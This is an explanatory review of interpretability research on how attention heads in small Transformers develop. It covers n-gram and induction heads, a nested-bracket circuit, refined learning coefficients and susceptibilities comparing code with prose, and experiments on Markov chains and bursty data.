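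Hoogland and colleagues present the sequence as a case study and expect that other architectures or datasets could produce a different one. The exact boundaries also depend on how strongly they smoothed the curve and how flat it had to be to count as level.

### From simple n-grams to nested brackets

Several heads change roles during training. At step 8,500, heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:7 still behave as simple n-gram heads. At that point, n-grams explain 70.1% of the tokens affected by head 0:7, including the endings of "Fitzgerald" and "transformation". By step 50,000, that share has fallen to 9.9%, and those words no longer appear among the head's most affected tokens.

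Second-layer heads take over some of the sequences that first-layer heads stop predicting. At first, head 0:0 predicts "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago", and head 1:0 shows no involvement. By the end of training, 1:0 predicts "ago" in these phrases, while 0:0 predicts it only as the end of a word, as in "Santiago". Similarly, 0:7 helps to predict "than" after "more" early in training, and 1:1 does so later.

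Wang and colleagues propose that the first-layer heads give up simple n-grams because they begin to support the second-layer heads on harder patterns. To test whether the first-layer heads do give up simple n-grams, they trained a one-layer model, which can predict n-grams and skip n-grams but nothing that needs two layers. They then estimated each head's refined local learning coefficient twice, once on real text and once with the one-layer model's predictions as the target. The second estimate indicates how much of the head's structure serves the simpler patterns. The two estimates are similar early in training and diverge from around the third stage. The second estimate falls in the first-layer memorised n-gram heads. In the second-layer memorised n-gram heads, it rises over the same period, then declines by a smaller amount.

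For the second half, they used path patching, which isolates the influence of some heads on one particular later head. The later head was 1:5, the main bracket matcher, and the texts were artificial sentences with parentheses. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model with the first-layer memorised n-gram heads mean-ablated, and save the output of 1:5.
2. Run the model again with every head intact.
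3. In this second run, replace the output of 1:5 with the saved one, and measure the loss.

Since everything else in the second run is normal, any increase in the loss comes from what 1:5 no longer receives from those first-layer heads. Ablating 1:5 itself sharply raises the loss on closing brackets, which confirms that the head matters for the task. When a quotation sits inside parentheses, so that the model must predict `”)`, patching raises the loss from about the time the first-layer heads change roles. With plain parentheses, patching raises the loss somewhat during the fourth stage but has little effect by the end of training. By then, 1:5 can close a single bracket without input from these heads, but not a nested pair.

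One simple possible explanation is that a first-layer head records, at an opening quotation mark, that a parenthesis was already open. When 1:5 later attends to that quotation mark, it could use this information to favour `”)` over `”` alone. This is a guess, because the patching experiment shows that 1:5 depends on the first-layer heads for nested brackets but not what information they supply.

The weights provide further evidence. Wang and colleagues measured K-composition between heads in the two layers, using the comparison of matrix sizes that Elhage and colleagues introduced:

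K-composition = ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)

Here W_QK is the product of the later head's query and key matrices, W_OV is the product of the earlier head's output and value matrices, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score between the memorised n-gram heads of the two layers falls in the second stage and rises again in the fourth. In that rise, each first-layer head's scores with all six memorised n-gram heads of the second layer increase almost in step. Composition with the induction heads declines over the same period. The score uses only the weights, so it shows that a connection is available but not that the model uses it on any given text. Patching provides evidence of use for 1:5, but Wang and colleagues did not report a comparable test for the other five second-layer heads. The evidence for a circuit is therefore stronger for nested brackets than for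 complex n-grams in general.

Wang and colleagues call this the multigram circuit and believe it is the first circuit for nested brackets found in a Transformer trained on natural language. The current-token head may also belong to the circuit. Its composition with the second-layer memorised n-gram heads rises steeply towards the end of the fourth stage and then drops just as steeply, and they do not yet understand why.

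These changes complicate comparisons between models trained on different text. If a model learns more slowly on one corpus, it may still have simple n-gram heads in the first layer at a step when the other model's heads have switched to handling brackets or induction. The two models' heads would then have different labels at that step, even if they later ended up with the same roles. Some runs on the same data also end with one induction head instead of two, so a difference of one head is weak evidence that the text caused it.

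## Testing which heads matter for code and which for prose

The sixteen labels describe each head's role on the Pile as a whole, which mixes code and prose. Researchers can keep the trained weights fixed and evaluate the model on code alone to find out which heads matter for code. A group at the research organisation Timaeus and the University of Melbourne has developed two measures for this. One is the refined local learning coefficient, computed on a chosen dataset instead of the whole corpus. The other is the susceptibility, which measures how a head responds when the data shift slightly towards that dataset.

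### The volume of equally good weights

Training ends at one setting of the weights, w*, but many nearby settings have almost the same loss. The local learning coefficient measures how fast the volume of such settings shrinks as the tolerance on the loss gets smaller. If V(ε) is the volume of settings near w* whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*, then

λ = − limit, as ε goes to 0, of log₂( V(ε/2) / V(ε) )

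In other words, λ is the number of bits needed to pick out the settings that remain when the tolerance is halved. A model with a single weight w and its minimum at zero shows how this works:

| Loss near the minimum | Settings within ε | Effect of halving ε | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2) | Range shrinks by a factor of 1.41 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | Range shrinks by a factor of 1.19 | 1/4 |
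| Constant | All | None | 0 |

When several weights affect the loss independently, their contributions to the coefficient add up, but weights that can compensate for each other contribute less. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the example of a loss of (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves this loss unchanged, so the two weights together have a coefficient of only 1/2.

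### Estimating the coefficient for one head and one dataset

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a space with three million dimensions. Wang and colleagues instead draw random settings near w*, with probability

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ × loss(w) − (γ/2) × ‖w − w*‖² )

The first term favours settings with a low loss, and the second keeps them close to w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at w*)

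For the loss w² in the table, without the γ term, the sampled settings have an average loss of 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, as it should. Flat directions add nothing, because moving along them doesn't raise the loss.

Wang and colleagues drew the samples with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with random noise added to every step. They set nβ to 30 and γ to 200, and ran four chains of 200 draws each.

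Two changes turn this into the refined coefficient. To restrict it to one head, they let only that head's weights vary and hold all the others at their trained values. To restrict it to one dataset, they compute the loss on that dataset, both when sampling and when averaging:

λ̂(head, dataset) = nβ × (average loss on the dataset with the head's weights perturbed − loss on the dataset at w*)

A high value on code means typical small changes to the head's weights make the model noticeably worse at predicting code. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the head holding a lot of information about patterns in code. A low value means the head's weights could change in many ways with little effect on how well the model predicts code.

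### The comparison between the Pile and GitHub

Wang and colleagues predicted that memorised n-gram heads in the second layer would have lower coefficients on GitHub code than on the Pile, because these heads store many sequences that are uncommon in code. They predicted that second-layer induction heads would have higher coefficients on code, because syntax and variable names recur there so often. Both predictions held at the end of training.

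Wang and colleagues had not used the coefficients to label the heads. The test also worked in Pythia-70M, a larger model with feed-forward layers, where the percentage difference between the two coefficients identified the only previous-token head. It also split the next layer's heads into two groups, and the group with the higher values matched the heads with high prefix-matching scores, with one exception.

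Code also differed from other text when Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient of the whole two-layer model on different datasets. For children's stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts and web text in English, French and Spanish, the curve over training was close to a shifted copy of the curve for the Pile. The curves for Python, C and HTML had a different shape, and the development of the induction circuit was more prominent on GitHub data than on the Pile. This suggests that code and prose differ in which of the model's abilities help predict them, as well as in how hard they are to predict.

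### How the two induction heads differ

At the end of training, heads 1:6 and 1:7 have nearly identical coefficients on the Pile, but the coefficient of 1:6 is much higher on GitHub code. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that 1:6 had specialised in induction patterns common in code.

They checked this by ablating each head and reading the contexts in which the loss rose most. The contexts for head 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters, while those for head 1:7 looked more like natural language. This difference supports the prediction, but the evidence comes from reading a selection of extreme cases. A stronger check would compare the average increase in loss on code and on prose after ablating each head.

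The coefficients on GitHub code also indicate that head 1:6 forms later than head 1:7. The coefficient of 1:6 both starts to level off and peaks several thousand steps after that of 1:7, in line with the ablation results. When either head is ablated, the in-context learning score falls at about the time the other head's coefficient peaks. The coefficient for the two heads' combined weights peaks when the intact model's score stops falling.

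The code in the Pile may have shaped head 1:6, but the order in which the heads formed suggests another explanation. Head 1:7 formed first and may have taken over the copying that helped most across the whole corpus, so that 1:6 could lower the loss mainly on what was left. In that case, 1:6 would have specialised because 1:7 was already there, and code would explain only what it specialised in. Without code in the corpus, 1:6 might still have formed and specialised in some other text with a lot of punctuation.

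Results from other training runs are inconclusive. Only two of four runs with different random seeds ended with a second induction head, so the Pile's code was not enough to guarantee one. Wang and colleagues write only that head 1:6 "may have been significantly influenced by code".

### Reliability of the estimates

The estimator assumes that w* is a local minimum, meaning that no nearby setting has a lower loss. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify this assumption and that it is unlikely to hold during training. For GitHub data, it is doubtful even at the end of training, because training minimised the loss on the Pile. Any nearby settings that predict code better than w* would lower the estimate.

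The true coefficient of a Transformer is also unknown, so the estimates can't be checked against it. Wang and colleagues do not guarantee the estimated values, but they have some confidence in the order of the heads. The GitHub comparison depends on more than the order within one dataset, because it also compares the same head across two datasets.

Another problem is that the sampled weights move some distance from the trained ones. With nβ at 30, a coefficient of 30 means that the loss rose by 1.0 on average, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token to 37% of its original value. Coefficients for single heads in this model are in the tens, so the estimates describe a fairly wide region around the trained weights, not just the immediate neighbourhood in the definition.

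Ji and colleagues found the same problem in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Under standard settings, the sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they kept the samples close enough to the original weights to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected little more than that restriction. So they used a different method, which samples only weights that leave the predictions nearly unchanged, and compared its results with those from ablation.

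On artificial strings of nested brackets, their estimates ranked the model's 144 heads and feed-forward layers in roughly the same order as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. Ji and colleagues had identified the bracket circuit only on the artificial strings, which may partly explain the drop. Still, the estimates may also be unreliable in the GitHub comparison, which uses natural data too.

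Ji and colleagues also looked at changes over training, using a related quantity that counts how many directions the loss constrains. Changes in this count tracked changes in the ablation effect fairly well among components outside the bracket circuit (0.47), but barely among the circuit's 26 components (0.09). They attribute the weak relationship in the circuit to components whose effect keeps growing along directions that the loss already constrains. A peak in the coefficient is therefore weak evidence of when a head becomes important, so the evidence for the timing of 1:6 and 1:7 comes mainly from the ablated in-context learning scores.

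Other measures characterise head 1:6 less clearly. Wang and colleagues found that ablation scores over training clearly distinguished head 1:7, but not head 1:6, from the memorised n-gram heads. They also tried the trace of the Hessian, a simpler measure of how sharply the loss curves around w*, but its values on GitHub data were too noisy to interpret.

### Susceptibilities

Comparing the Pile with GitHub replaces one dataset with another entirely. *Structural Inference* considers a small shift instead. The new distribution is a mixture:

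q_h = (1 − h) × Pile + h × GitHub

For a head C, let φ_C be the rise in the loss on the Pile when only that head's weights move away from their trained values. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ_C changes as h increases from zero, divided by nβ. It can also be written as a covariance:

χ = − Cov( φ_C , loss on GitHub − loss on the Pile )

The second form makes the method practical because researchers don't need to retrain the model or draw new samples for every dataset. They can draw perturbed weights for the original distribution and check whether the perturbations that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on code by more.

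The same formula works for a single token in its context, with the loss on that token in place of the loss on GitHub. Suppose that three perturbations of a head have the following effects, where "excess loss" is the loss on a token minus the average loss:

| Perturbation | Rise in overall loss | Excess loss on token A | Excess loss on token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
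| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Susceptibility | | −0.020 | +0.007 |

The more a perturbation damages the head, the worse the model predicts token A relative to other tokens. The head seems to help with A, and its susceptibility is negative, which *Structural Inference* calls expression. For token B, more damage improves the relative prediction, so the susceptibility is positive, which the paper calls suppression. This example is slightly simplified, because the actual estimate averages the excess loss over samples in which all of the model's weights vary.

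The researchers subtracted each head's mean before analysing the values, so the signs are relative to the head's response to other tokens. "Suppression" is a statistical label, as they tested whether heads with positive susceptibilities directly lower the logits of the tokens concerned and found no such relation.

*Structural Inference* shows that a head's susceptibility is approximately proportional to the rate at which its refined coefficient changes as the data shift. The match is not exact because the coefficient measures the loss on the shifted data, whereas φ_C always measures the loss on the Pile. A head's coefficient can therefore rise on code while its susceptibility is negative.

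### The response matrix and the induction circuit

*Structural Inference* applies this method to the same two-layer model, using subsets of the Pile that include GitHub code, legal opinions, patents, emails and scientific papers. The researchers sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset and arranged the susceptibilities in a response matrix for each layer, with one row per token and one column per head. They then used principal component analysis, which finds combinations of heads whose responses vary together and ranks them by how much variance they explain.

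| Component | Variance, first layer | Variance, second layer | Heads | Main contrast between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | All heads in the same direction | Word endings, induction patterns and closing delimiters against word starts and spaces |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7 against the rest | Induction patterns against word endings |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Five heads, including 0:7, 1:3, 1:4 and 1:5, against others | Closing delimiters against other tokens |

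Almost all of the variance comes from responses the heads share, which mostly follow word boundaries. The induction circuit appears in the second component, where its heads express induction patterns and the other heads, including the memorised n-gram heads, suppress them. The reverse holds for word endings, which the induction heads suppress and the other heads express. The three bracket-matching heads appear in the third component, though less cleanly.

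This component explains only 0.39% of the variance, but several checks suggest that it is not noise. It separates the induction circuit from the other heads in all four training runs, even though different heads form the circuit in each. It also changes little when the researchers draw new samples of tokens. In a separate analysis, they used the susceptibilities of whole datasets at 29 points in training and found that one component picked out the six memorised n-gram heads of the second layer and another picked out the two induction heads.

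Susceptibilities tend to rise as the context gets longer, and they rise fastest in the memorised n-gram heads of the second layer. The researchers suggest that the suppression of induction patterns may also partly explain this, since longer contexts contain more recurring pairs for these heads to suppress.

The paper's claim that the method "finds the induction circuit" depends partly on how that circuit is defined. The second component includes the current-token head 0:5, which the standard induction circuit does not need and which may belong to the multigram circuit instead. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) defines the induction circuit to include this head. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 separate from the rest of their layer under either definition.

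### Why a head responds to code

Part of previous-token head 0:1's apparent response to code is a response to spaces, which are common in code because of indentation. The head has an unusually negative susceptibility to GitHub code, which could mean that it supports the copying of variable names, but *Structural Inference* finds that the single-space token contributes most to this response. The researchers compared 0:1 with 0:0, a memorised n-gram head, on about 163,000 tokens of code, of which about 43,000 were spaces. The average susceptibility to a space was −1.89 for 0:1 and −1.49 for 0:0. This difference accounts for a little under a third of the gap between the heads' total negative susceptibilities.

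*Embryology of a Language Model* examines spaces more closely. It gives each token a list of 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and uses a method called UMAP to place tokens with similar lists close together on a map. As training progressed, spaces that followed other spaces formed a separate group. By the end, their position on the map depended on how many spaces came before them, which suggests that the model counts spaces. The paper does not identify a mechanism, and the counting may involve many heads. The tokeniser probably contributes too, since it often leaves spaces as separate tokens.

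The maps also show the induction circuit forming. The response to induction patterns changes slowly from around step 2,000, then rapidly from shortly before step 10,000. The slow phase fits the earlier finding that the circuit's heads start to compose long before their prefix-matching scores rise. The maps have a similar overall arrangement in all four training runs. The paper concludes that this arrangement depends partly on the architecture and the data, while chance determines which head takes which role.

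Susceptibilities to single tokens can separate code-like from ordinary uses of the same word. In scientific papers, head 0:0's susceptibility to the token "to" tends to be positive in normal sentences and negative in LaTeX commands such as `\to`. A total over the dataset would hide this distinction, and it can also be close to zero because large positive and negative responses cancel out. For head 0:0 on web text, the positive susceptibilities add up to about 128,000 and the negative ones to about −130,000.

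The size of a head's response to code is also hard to compare with the size of its response to legal text, because a dataset that differs more from the Pile produces a bigger shift for the same value of h. *Structural Inference* therefore advises against reading much into such comparisons. Comparing different heads on the same dataset avoids this problem.

*Structural Inference* acknowledges the quality of its sampling as its main limitation. Successive samples are correlated, and the effect of the sampling settings is poorly understood. The researchers mix in only 10% of the new dataset, partly because w* is less likely to be a minimum after a large shift. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since analyzing all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B at a single point in training cost about $5,000. But larger models have more complex patterns, and in 2026 *Towards Spectroscopy* still described the earlier results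 as established for very small language models.

Susceptibilities also differ from ablation effects. For two heads on GitHub code and on mathematics problems, *Structural Inference* found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and the rise in its loss after the head was ablated. The researchers take this as a sign that susceptibilities add new information. So a head's strong response to code does not show that the model would predict code much worse without that head.

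A susceptibility is defined using a shift in the data, such as adding code, but it is calculated from the finished model and covers only weights close to the trained ones. It therefore doesn't measure the effect of adding code during training. Extra code would affect every training step, including the early ones, when a head could still have taken a different role. A head that responds strongly to code could have formed because of repetition in prose, and code could have helped to form a head that later became equally useful for code and prose. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to retrain the model on altered text, which susceptibilities can help them choose.

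## Training on Markov chains to see which in-context n-gram heads form

Researchers can learn most clearly from retraining how data shapes a model when they write the rules that generate the data. They can design synthetic sequences that make memorised n-grams useless, so the model has to rely on the context.

### A new chain for every sequence

Most of these experiments use Markov chains. In a chain of order 1 over three symbols, a table has one row for each symbol, giving the probabilities of the symbol that follows it. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) uses a new random table for every training sequence, with all possible rows equally likely. Memorising a table would not help, because the model never sees the same one again. It can only learn what all the sequences have in common, which is the distribution the researchers draw the tables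 from, called the prior.

The prior also determines the best possible prediction. For order 1 it is almost exactly

p(B after A) = (times B has followed A + 1) / (times A has had a successor + number of symbols)

If A has had five successors so far, three of them B, the estimate is (3 + 1) / (5 + 3) = 0.5. An induction head that attends equally to all five successors would give 0.6. The difference shrinks as the context grows.

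Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only Transformers on sequences of 100 symbols, mostly with two or three different symbols. The loss fell in steps. At first the models gave every symbol the same probability. They soon switched to a unigram strategy, which predicts each symbol in proportion to its frequency in the context and ignores the order. After a long plateau, the loss dropped again, to nearly the best possible value. By then the two layers' attention patterns matched the standard induction circuit, even though the training data contained no natural language. One-layer models never got past the unigram level, even with eight times as much training.

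The steps resemble the stages that Hoogland and colleagues saw on the Pile. However, the early bigram stage on the Pile relied on frequencies learned from the whole corpus, while here even the unigram strategy requires counting tokens within the current sequence.

### How token frequencies affect the timing

The long plateau suggests that the unigram strategy delays the induction circuit. Edelman and colleagues tested this by varying two-symbol chains. At one extreme, the two rows of the transition table were nearly the same, so the unigram strategy was close to optimal. At the other, the rows were near mirror images, so both symbols were about equally common and their frequencies carried no information. Models trained on the mirrored chains learned much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains.

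This experiment shows that a property of the data can change how soon an induction head forms, though it doesn't show exactly which property is responsible. Mirroring removes the information in the frequencies, but it also makes the rows more different. On average, the probability of a given symbol differs between the two rows by a third in the original chains and by a half in exactly mirrored chains, so using the previous token also lowers the loss more in the mirrored chains.

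A calculation supports the explanation that the unigram strategy interferes with learning. Edelman and colleagues worked out the first two training steps of a simplified linear model with two symbols. In the first step, the second layer starts to match each symbol with itself, and the weights for these matches grow about four times as fast as those between different symbols. The first layer has no useful signal yet, and its gradient mostly favours the current position, as the unigram strategy does. The gradient favours the previous position only in the second step, once the second layer has begun to match. With mirrored rows, the strong initial pull towards the current position disappears.

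### Matching more than one token

In a chain of order k, the next token depends on the last k tokens, so a head has to match all of them. Two attention layers can do this with k heads in the first layer and one in the second. The first-layer heads copy the tokens at distances 1, 2, and so on up to k, so that every position holds its own token and the k tokens before it. The second-layer head then compares the last k tokens of the sequence with the k tokens before each earlier position. In the version by D'Angelo and colleagues, the attention score from the final position T to position j is

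score(j) = β₁ × [x_T = x_(j−1)] + β₂ × [x_(T−1) = x_(j−2)] + … + β_k × [x_(T−k+1) = x_(j−k)]

where each bracket is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The head attends in proportion to exp(score) and averages the tokens it finds there.

Take k = 2 and the sequence "a b b a b b". The last two tokens are "b b", and four positions have two tokens before them:

| Position | Token | Two tokens before it | What matches "b b" | Score |
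|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | b | a b | The more recent token | β₁ |
| 4 | a | b b | Both tokens | β₁ + β₂ |
| 5 | b | b a | The older token | β₂ |
| 6 | b | a b | The more recent token | β₁ |

If β₁ and β₂ are very large, the model does strict trigram counting, putting nearly all its attention on position 4 and predicting "a".

Edelman and colleagues found that attention-only models with three heads per layer learn Markov chains of order 2. When trained on sequences of 200 tokens, the models went through four stages, making uniform, then unigram, then bigram and finally trigram predictions. Models with a single head per layer never did better than bigram predictions.

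However, *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that one head per layer is enough for any order k if the model also has feed-forward layers and layer normalisation, which rescales vectors. Its constructions use heads that blend the last k tokens in proportions such as 1 : 3 : 9, so the blend preserves which token was at which distance. The numerical precision these constructions need grows with k. The number of previous-token heads in a model therefore does not determine the longest context it can match.

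A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. *What One Cannot, Two Can* also includes a proof about training, for a simplified model on first-order chains. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) gives one for a two-layer Transformer on chains where the next token can depend on several earlier ones. In this second proof, the feed-forward layer first learns which distances matter, then each first-layer head learns to attend to the token at one of those distances, and finally the weights of the second attention layer grow.

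### Why training pauses at lower orders

The proof by Chen and colleagues doesn't explain the plateaus. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, point out that it uses a three-stage training procedure and starts the heads on different tokens, which removes the stepwise learning. They study the loss itself instead. Their main result is that weights that implement a lower-order count are near-stationary points, where the gradient almost vanishes and training makes little progress.

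To improve, a model that counts bigrams on data from an order-2 Markov chain needs a first-layer head that copies the token two places back and a second-layer head that compares the copies. In the bigram solution, the spare first-layer head writes nothing and the second layer doesn't read from the place where that head would write, so changing either the head or the second layer alone has no effect.

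Small changes to the weights already in use do not move the model past the bigram estimate, because they alter the prediction in a way that depends only on the most recent token. The model's errors also depend on the older token, but they average to zero over all sequences from the same chain that end in the same token, since the bigram estimate is already the correct average.

Varre and colleagues checked this on order-2 Markov chains with five symbols and sequences of 32 tokens. Their model had two heads in the first layer. Both began by attending evenly to all earlier tokens, and on a later plateau both attended to the previous token. Then one shifted its attention to the token two places back, and the loss fell to the trigram level. During the plateau before this shift, both heads would have scored as previous-token heads, although one later changed roles.

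Both heads used the previous token first, even though the older token is just as informative under this experiment's prior. A likely reason is that, in this architecture, the model needs only one copying head to match the most recent token, since the final position already holds it. To match the older token alone, the model needs two copying heads, one to bring that token to the final position and another to copy from distance 2 at the earlier positions.

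The result about the gradient is exact only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. It also doesn't explain how training leaves a plateau. Varre and colleagues attribute the escape to curvature in the loss or to random noise. They consider the assumption of infinite sequence length the more serious limitation, because it was unclear which estimate a Transformer learns from a short sequence, even at the end of training.

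### Smoothing the counts

Strict counting works badly on short sequences. With five symbols there are 25 possible two-token contexts, so in a sequence of 32 tokens many of them occur once or not at all. After a single match, strict counting gives one token a probability of 1 and all the others 0. N-gram models have long avoided this by smoothing, which moves some probability to tokens that have not followed the exact context.

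D'Angelo and colleagues show that the same two-layer circuit smooths its counts if the weights β are moderate. Without a start-of-text token, the prediction is

p(next = m) = (sum of exp(score(j)) over positions j that hold m) / (sum of exp(score(j)) over all positions j)

where j covers the positions with k tokens before them. In "a b b a b b", one full match precedes "a" and three one-token matches precede "b". If both weights equal β, the probability of "a" is

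exp(2β) / (exp(2β) + 3 exp(β))

| β | Weight of the full match | Weight of each one-token match | Probability of "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 7.4 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 22,026 | 148 | 0.98 |

At β = 0.5, three partial matches outweigh one full match, and the model favours "b". Positions that match neither token also count, each with a weight of 1, although this short sequence has none. When the full context has never occurred, its term is missing and the prediction depends on the shorter matches.

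A start token provides a second way to smooth. The head can give it a fixed amount of attention whatever the sequence contains, and the construction spreads this amount evenly over the vocabulary, which adds the same constant to every count. With five symbols, a constant of 1 and very large β, the three partial matches in the example make no difference. The probability of "a" is (1 + 1) / (1 + 5), or 0.33, and each of the other symbols gets 0.17.

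### How the prior changes the attention pattern

The better kind of smoothing depends on how the chains are drawn. D'Angelo and colleagues compared two priors for chains of order 2 with five symbols. Under the independent prior, they drew the probabilities for each two-token context separately, so what followed "a b" carries no information about what follows "b b". Adding a constant to the counts is then the best strategy. Under the hierarchical prior, they first drew probabilities for each single token, then centred those for "a b" and "b b" on the ones for "b". The two contexts tend to have similar successors, so matching only the last token still helps predict the next one.

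They trained several two-layer models, including a standard Transformer with a feed-forward layer, for a million steps, and examined the second-layer head:

| Prior | Start token | Where the second-layer head attends |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | Full and partial matches |
| Independent | Yes | Full matches and the start token |
| Hierarchical | Yes | Full and partial matches, even with a start token available |

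The last two rows differ because of the training data. Both models had a start token, but only the one trained on data with informative partial matches used those matches. It also gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than to one on the older token, which fits the way the hierarchical prior links contexts. D'Angelo and colleagues do not prove that these weights are optimal. Still, a version of the circuit in which only β₁ and β₂ were trained predicted as well as the fully trained models, and all of them did better than adding any fixed constant.

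The first two rows have the same data but different attention patterns. Without a start token, the model attends to partial matches even though they carry no information about the current context. The tokens that follow these matches are varied enough to work as a rough substitute for a constant. So attention to partial matches doesn't by itself show that the training data made them informative. Comparisons of heads across corpora need to keep the start token the same.

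Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested how the prior affects prediction on larger chains, with 64 symbols. In some chains, all the rows shared an underlying preference for certain tokens, while in others they did not. When a token occurs for the first time, there is no earlier successor to copy. In such cases, after 64 tokens, a Transformer trained on chains with a shared preference still beat a uniform guess by 0.79 bits. With no shared preference, the gain was below 0.0005 bits.

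They also varied how strongly each row of the transition matrix concentrates on a few successors. When successive tokens were independent, the order of the earlier tokens gave no gain. With moderately concentrated rows, the gain after 64 tokens was 0.263 bits, compared with 0.262 for the best possible predictor. Like more reliable repetition in text, higher concentration makes a token's earlier successor a better guide to its next one.

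But a small model may not learn a pattern even when it is useful. In one test, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of independent parts, and the assignment of pairs to symbols changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the two-layer models were 0.13 to 0.14 bits worse than a predictor that knew the chain, while a method that ignored the hidden pairs was 0.12 bits worse. Eight-layer models trained on four times as many sequences reduced the gap to 0.04 bits, close to the best possible result.

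### Random formal languages

Markov chains have a fixed order, which ordinary text does not. Akyürek and colleagues avoided this restriction by generating strings from random finite automata, each with 4 to 12 states and up to four equally likely transitions out of each state. Each training example contains 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, and the test automata do not appear in training. The correct prediction depends on the automaton's current state, which the last two or three symbols may not identify.

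The Transformers nevertheless behaved much like n-gram counters. The in-context n-gram head in the eight-layer model did not seem to favour symbols that came from the same state. Akyürek and colleagues also compared predictions by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for those with no overlap. A 12-layer model's predictions were 0.21 from a trigram counter's and 0.36 from the true probabilities. They were closest, at 0.16, to those of a small network that received only unigram, bigram and trigram frequencies from the context and learned how to combine them. A two-layer model's predictions were closer to a bigram counter's (0.20) than to a trigram counter's (0.25).

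These models were trained on only 2,500 examples, so their predictions may differ from the true probabilities partly because they had too little data. The Transformers' hidden vectors also contained some information about the automaton's state, more than those of other architectures. Most of the models' predictions resembled n-gram counting, but this does not rule out that the models partly represented the states.

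### What carries over to ordinary text

Akyürek and colleagues then tested whether in-context n-gram heads are useful on natural text. They built fixed heads that attend evenly to the tokens right after earlier matches of one, two or three tokens, and used them to replace two ordinary layers of the same size in language models with 340 million parameters. After training on 7 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned corpus of mostly web text, the Transformer with these heads had a perplexity of 15.82, which was 6.7% lower than the 16.96 it had without them. In GLA, a recurrent architecture, heads that matched only one token lowered perplexity by 0.11 and the full set lowered it by 0.41, so longer matches help on natural text too.

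The gain also implies that the ordinary Transformer had not learned to do this well enough by itself. The experiment shows that in-context n-gram heads help a model predict real text, but it does not show that training on real text produces them.

Smoothing probably carries over to natural language as well. Contexts that end in the same word often have similar continuations, as they do under the hierarchical prior, so we would expect heads that mix matches of different lengths and give the most recent token the most weight. The Redwood test of an induction head fits this, since one-token and two-token matches together explained more of the head's effect than one-token matches alone. D'Angelo and colleagues leave natural text to future work.

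The amount of repetition is much less realistic. A sequence of 100 tokens over three symbols contains at most nine different pairs of adjacent tokens. Its repetition frequency is at least 0.97 and its reliability at least 0.92 by Aoyama and colleagues' formulas, compared with 0.34 and 0.35 for the Pile in contexts of 64 tokens. Training on Markov chains shows which circuit forms when copying is nearly always possible, but not how little repetition is enough for a circuit to form.

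Training on ordinary text also makes memorisation possible, which using a fresh Markov chain for every sequence rules out. Memorisation then competes with copying, as it does with synthetic training data drawn from a limited number of chains.

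## Finding how much repetition an induction head needs

Researchers have varied one property of the training data at a time to find out how much repetition makes a model copy when it could also memorise. They first used sequences of labelled images, and later used text generated with a chosen amount of repetition.

### Burstiness, number of classes and skew

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer Transformer on images of handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. Each training sequence has eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the model must predict. A character keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can memorise every character's label. If the ninth image's character also appears among the first eight, the model can instead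 copy the label from there.

In a "bursty" sequence, the final character appears three times among the eight. A second character also appears three times, so the model can't just pick the most common label. The other sequences contain random characters, so the final one usually hasn't appeared earlier and the model has to recall its label from memory. Chan and colleagues tested copying on characters the model had never seen, with labels assigned at random in each sequence, and tested memorising on familiar characters that did not occur earlier in the sequence.

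| Change to the training data | Copying | Memorising |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share of bursty sequences | Better | Worse |
| More characters, each therefore rarer | Better | Worse |
| More variation among images of one character | Better | Worse |
| More skewed character frequencies | Worse | Better for common characters |

Copying needed both burstiness and a large number of characters. With 1,600 characters, the model memorised labels more slowly than with fewer, even when it had seen each character equally often. Copying also improved when a character had several possible labels but kept the same one throughout a sequence, much as a variable name can have a different meaning in each file.

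In most of these experiments, a model that copied well memorised badly. The exception was training on skewed frequencies, where the character of rank x appears with probability proportional to 1/x^α. At α = 0, all 12,800 characters were equally rare, and the model only copied. At high values, it mostly memorised the common characters. At α = 1, roughly the skew of words in natural languages, it did both. By the formula, the ten most common characters then make up about 29% of the total, so they appear often enough to memorise, while thousands of others remain rare. The model did not memorise the rare ones at any value of α.

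Chan and colleagues measured what their models could do but did not identify the heads responsible. In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2024) reproduced the main effects in a minimal attention-only network and described the network's induction head with three parameters.

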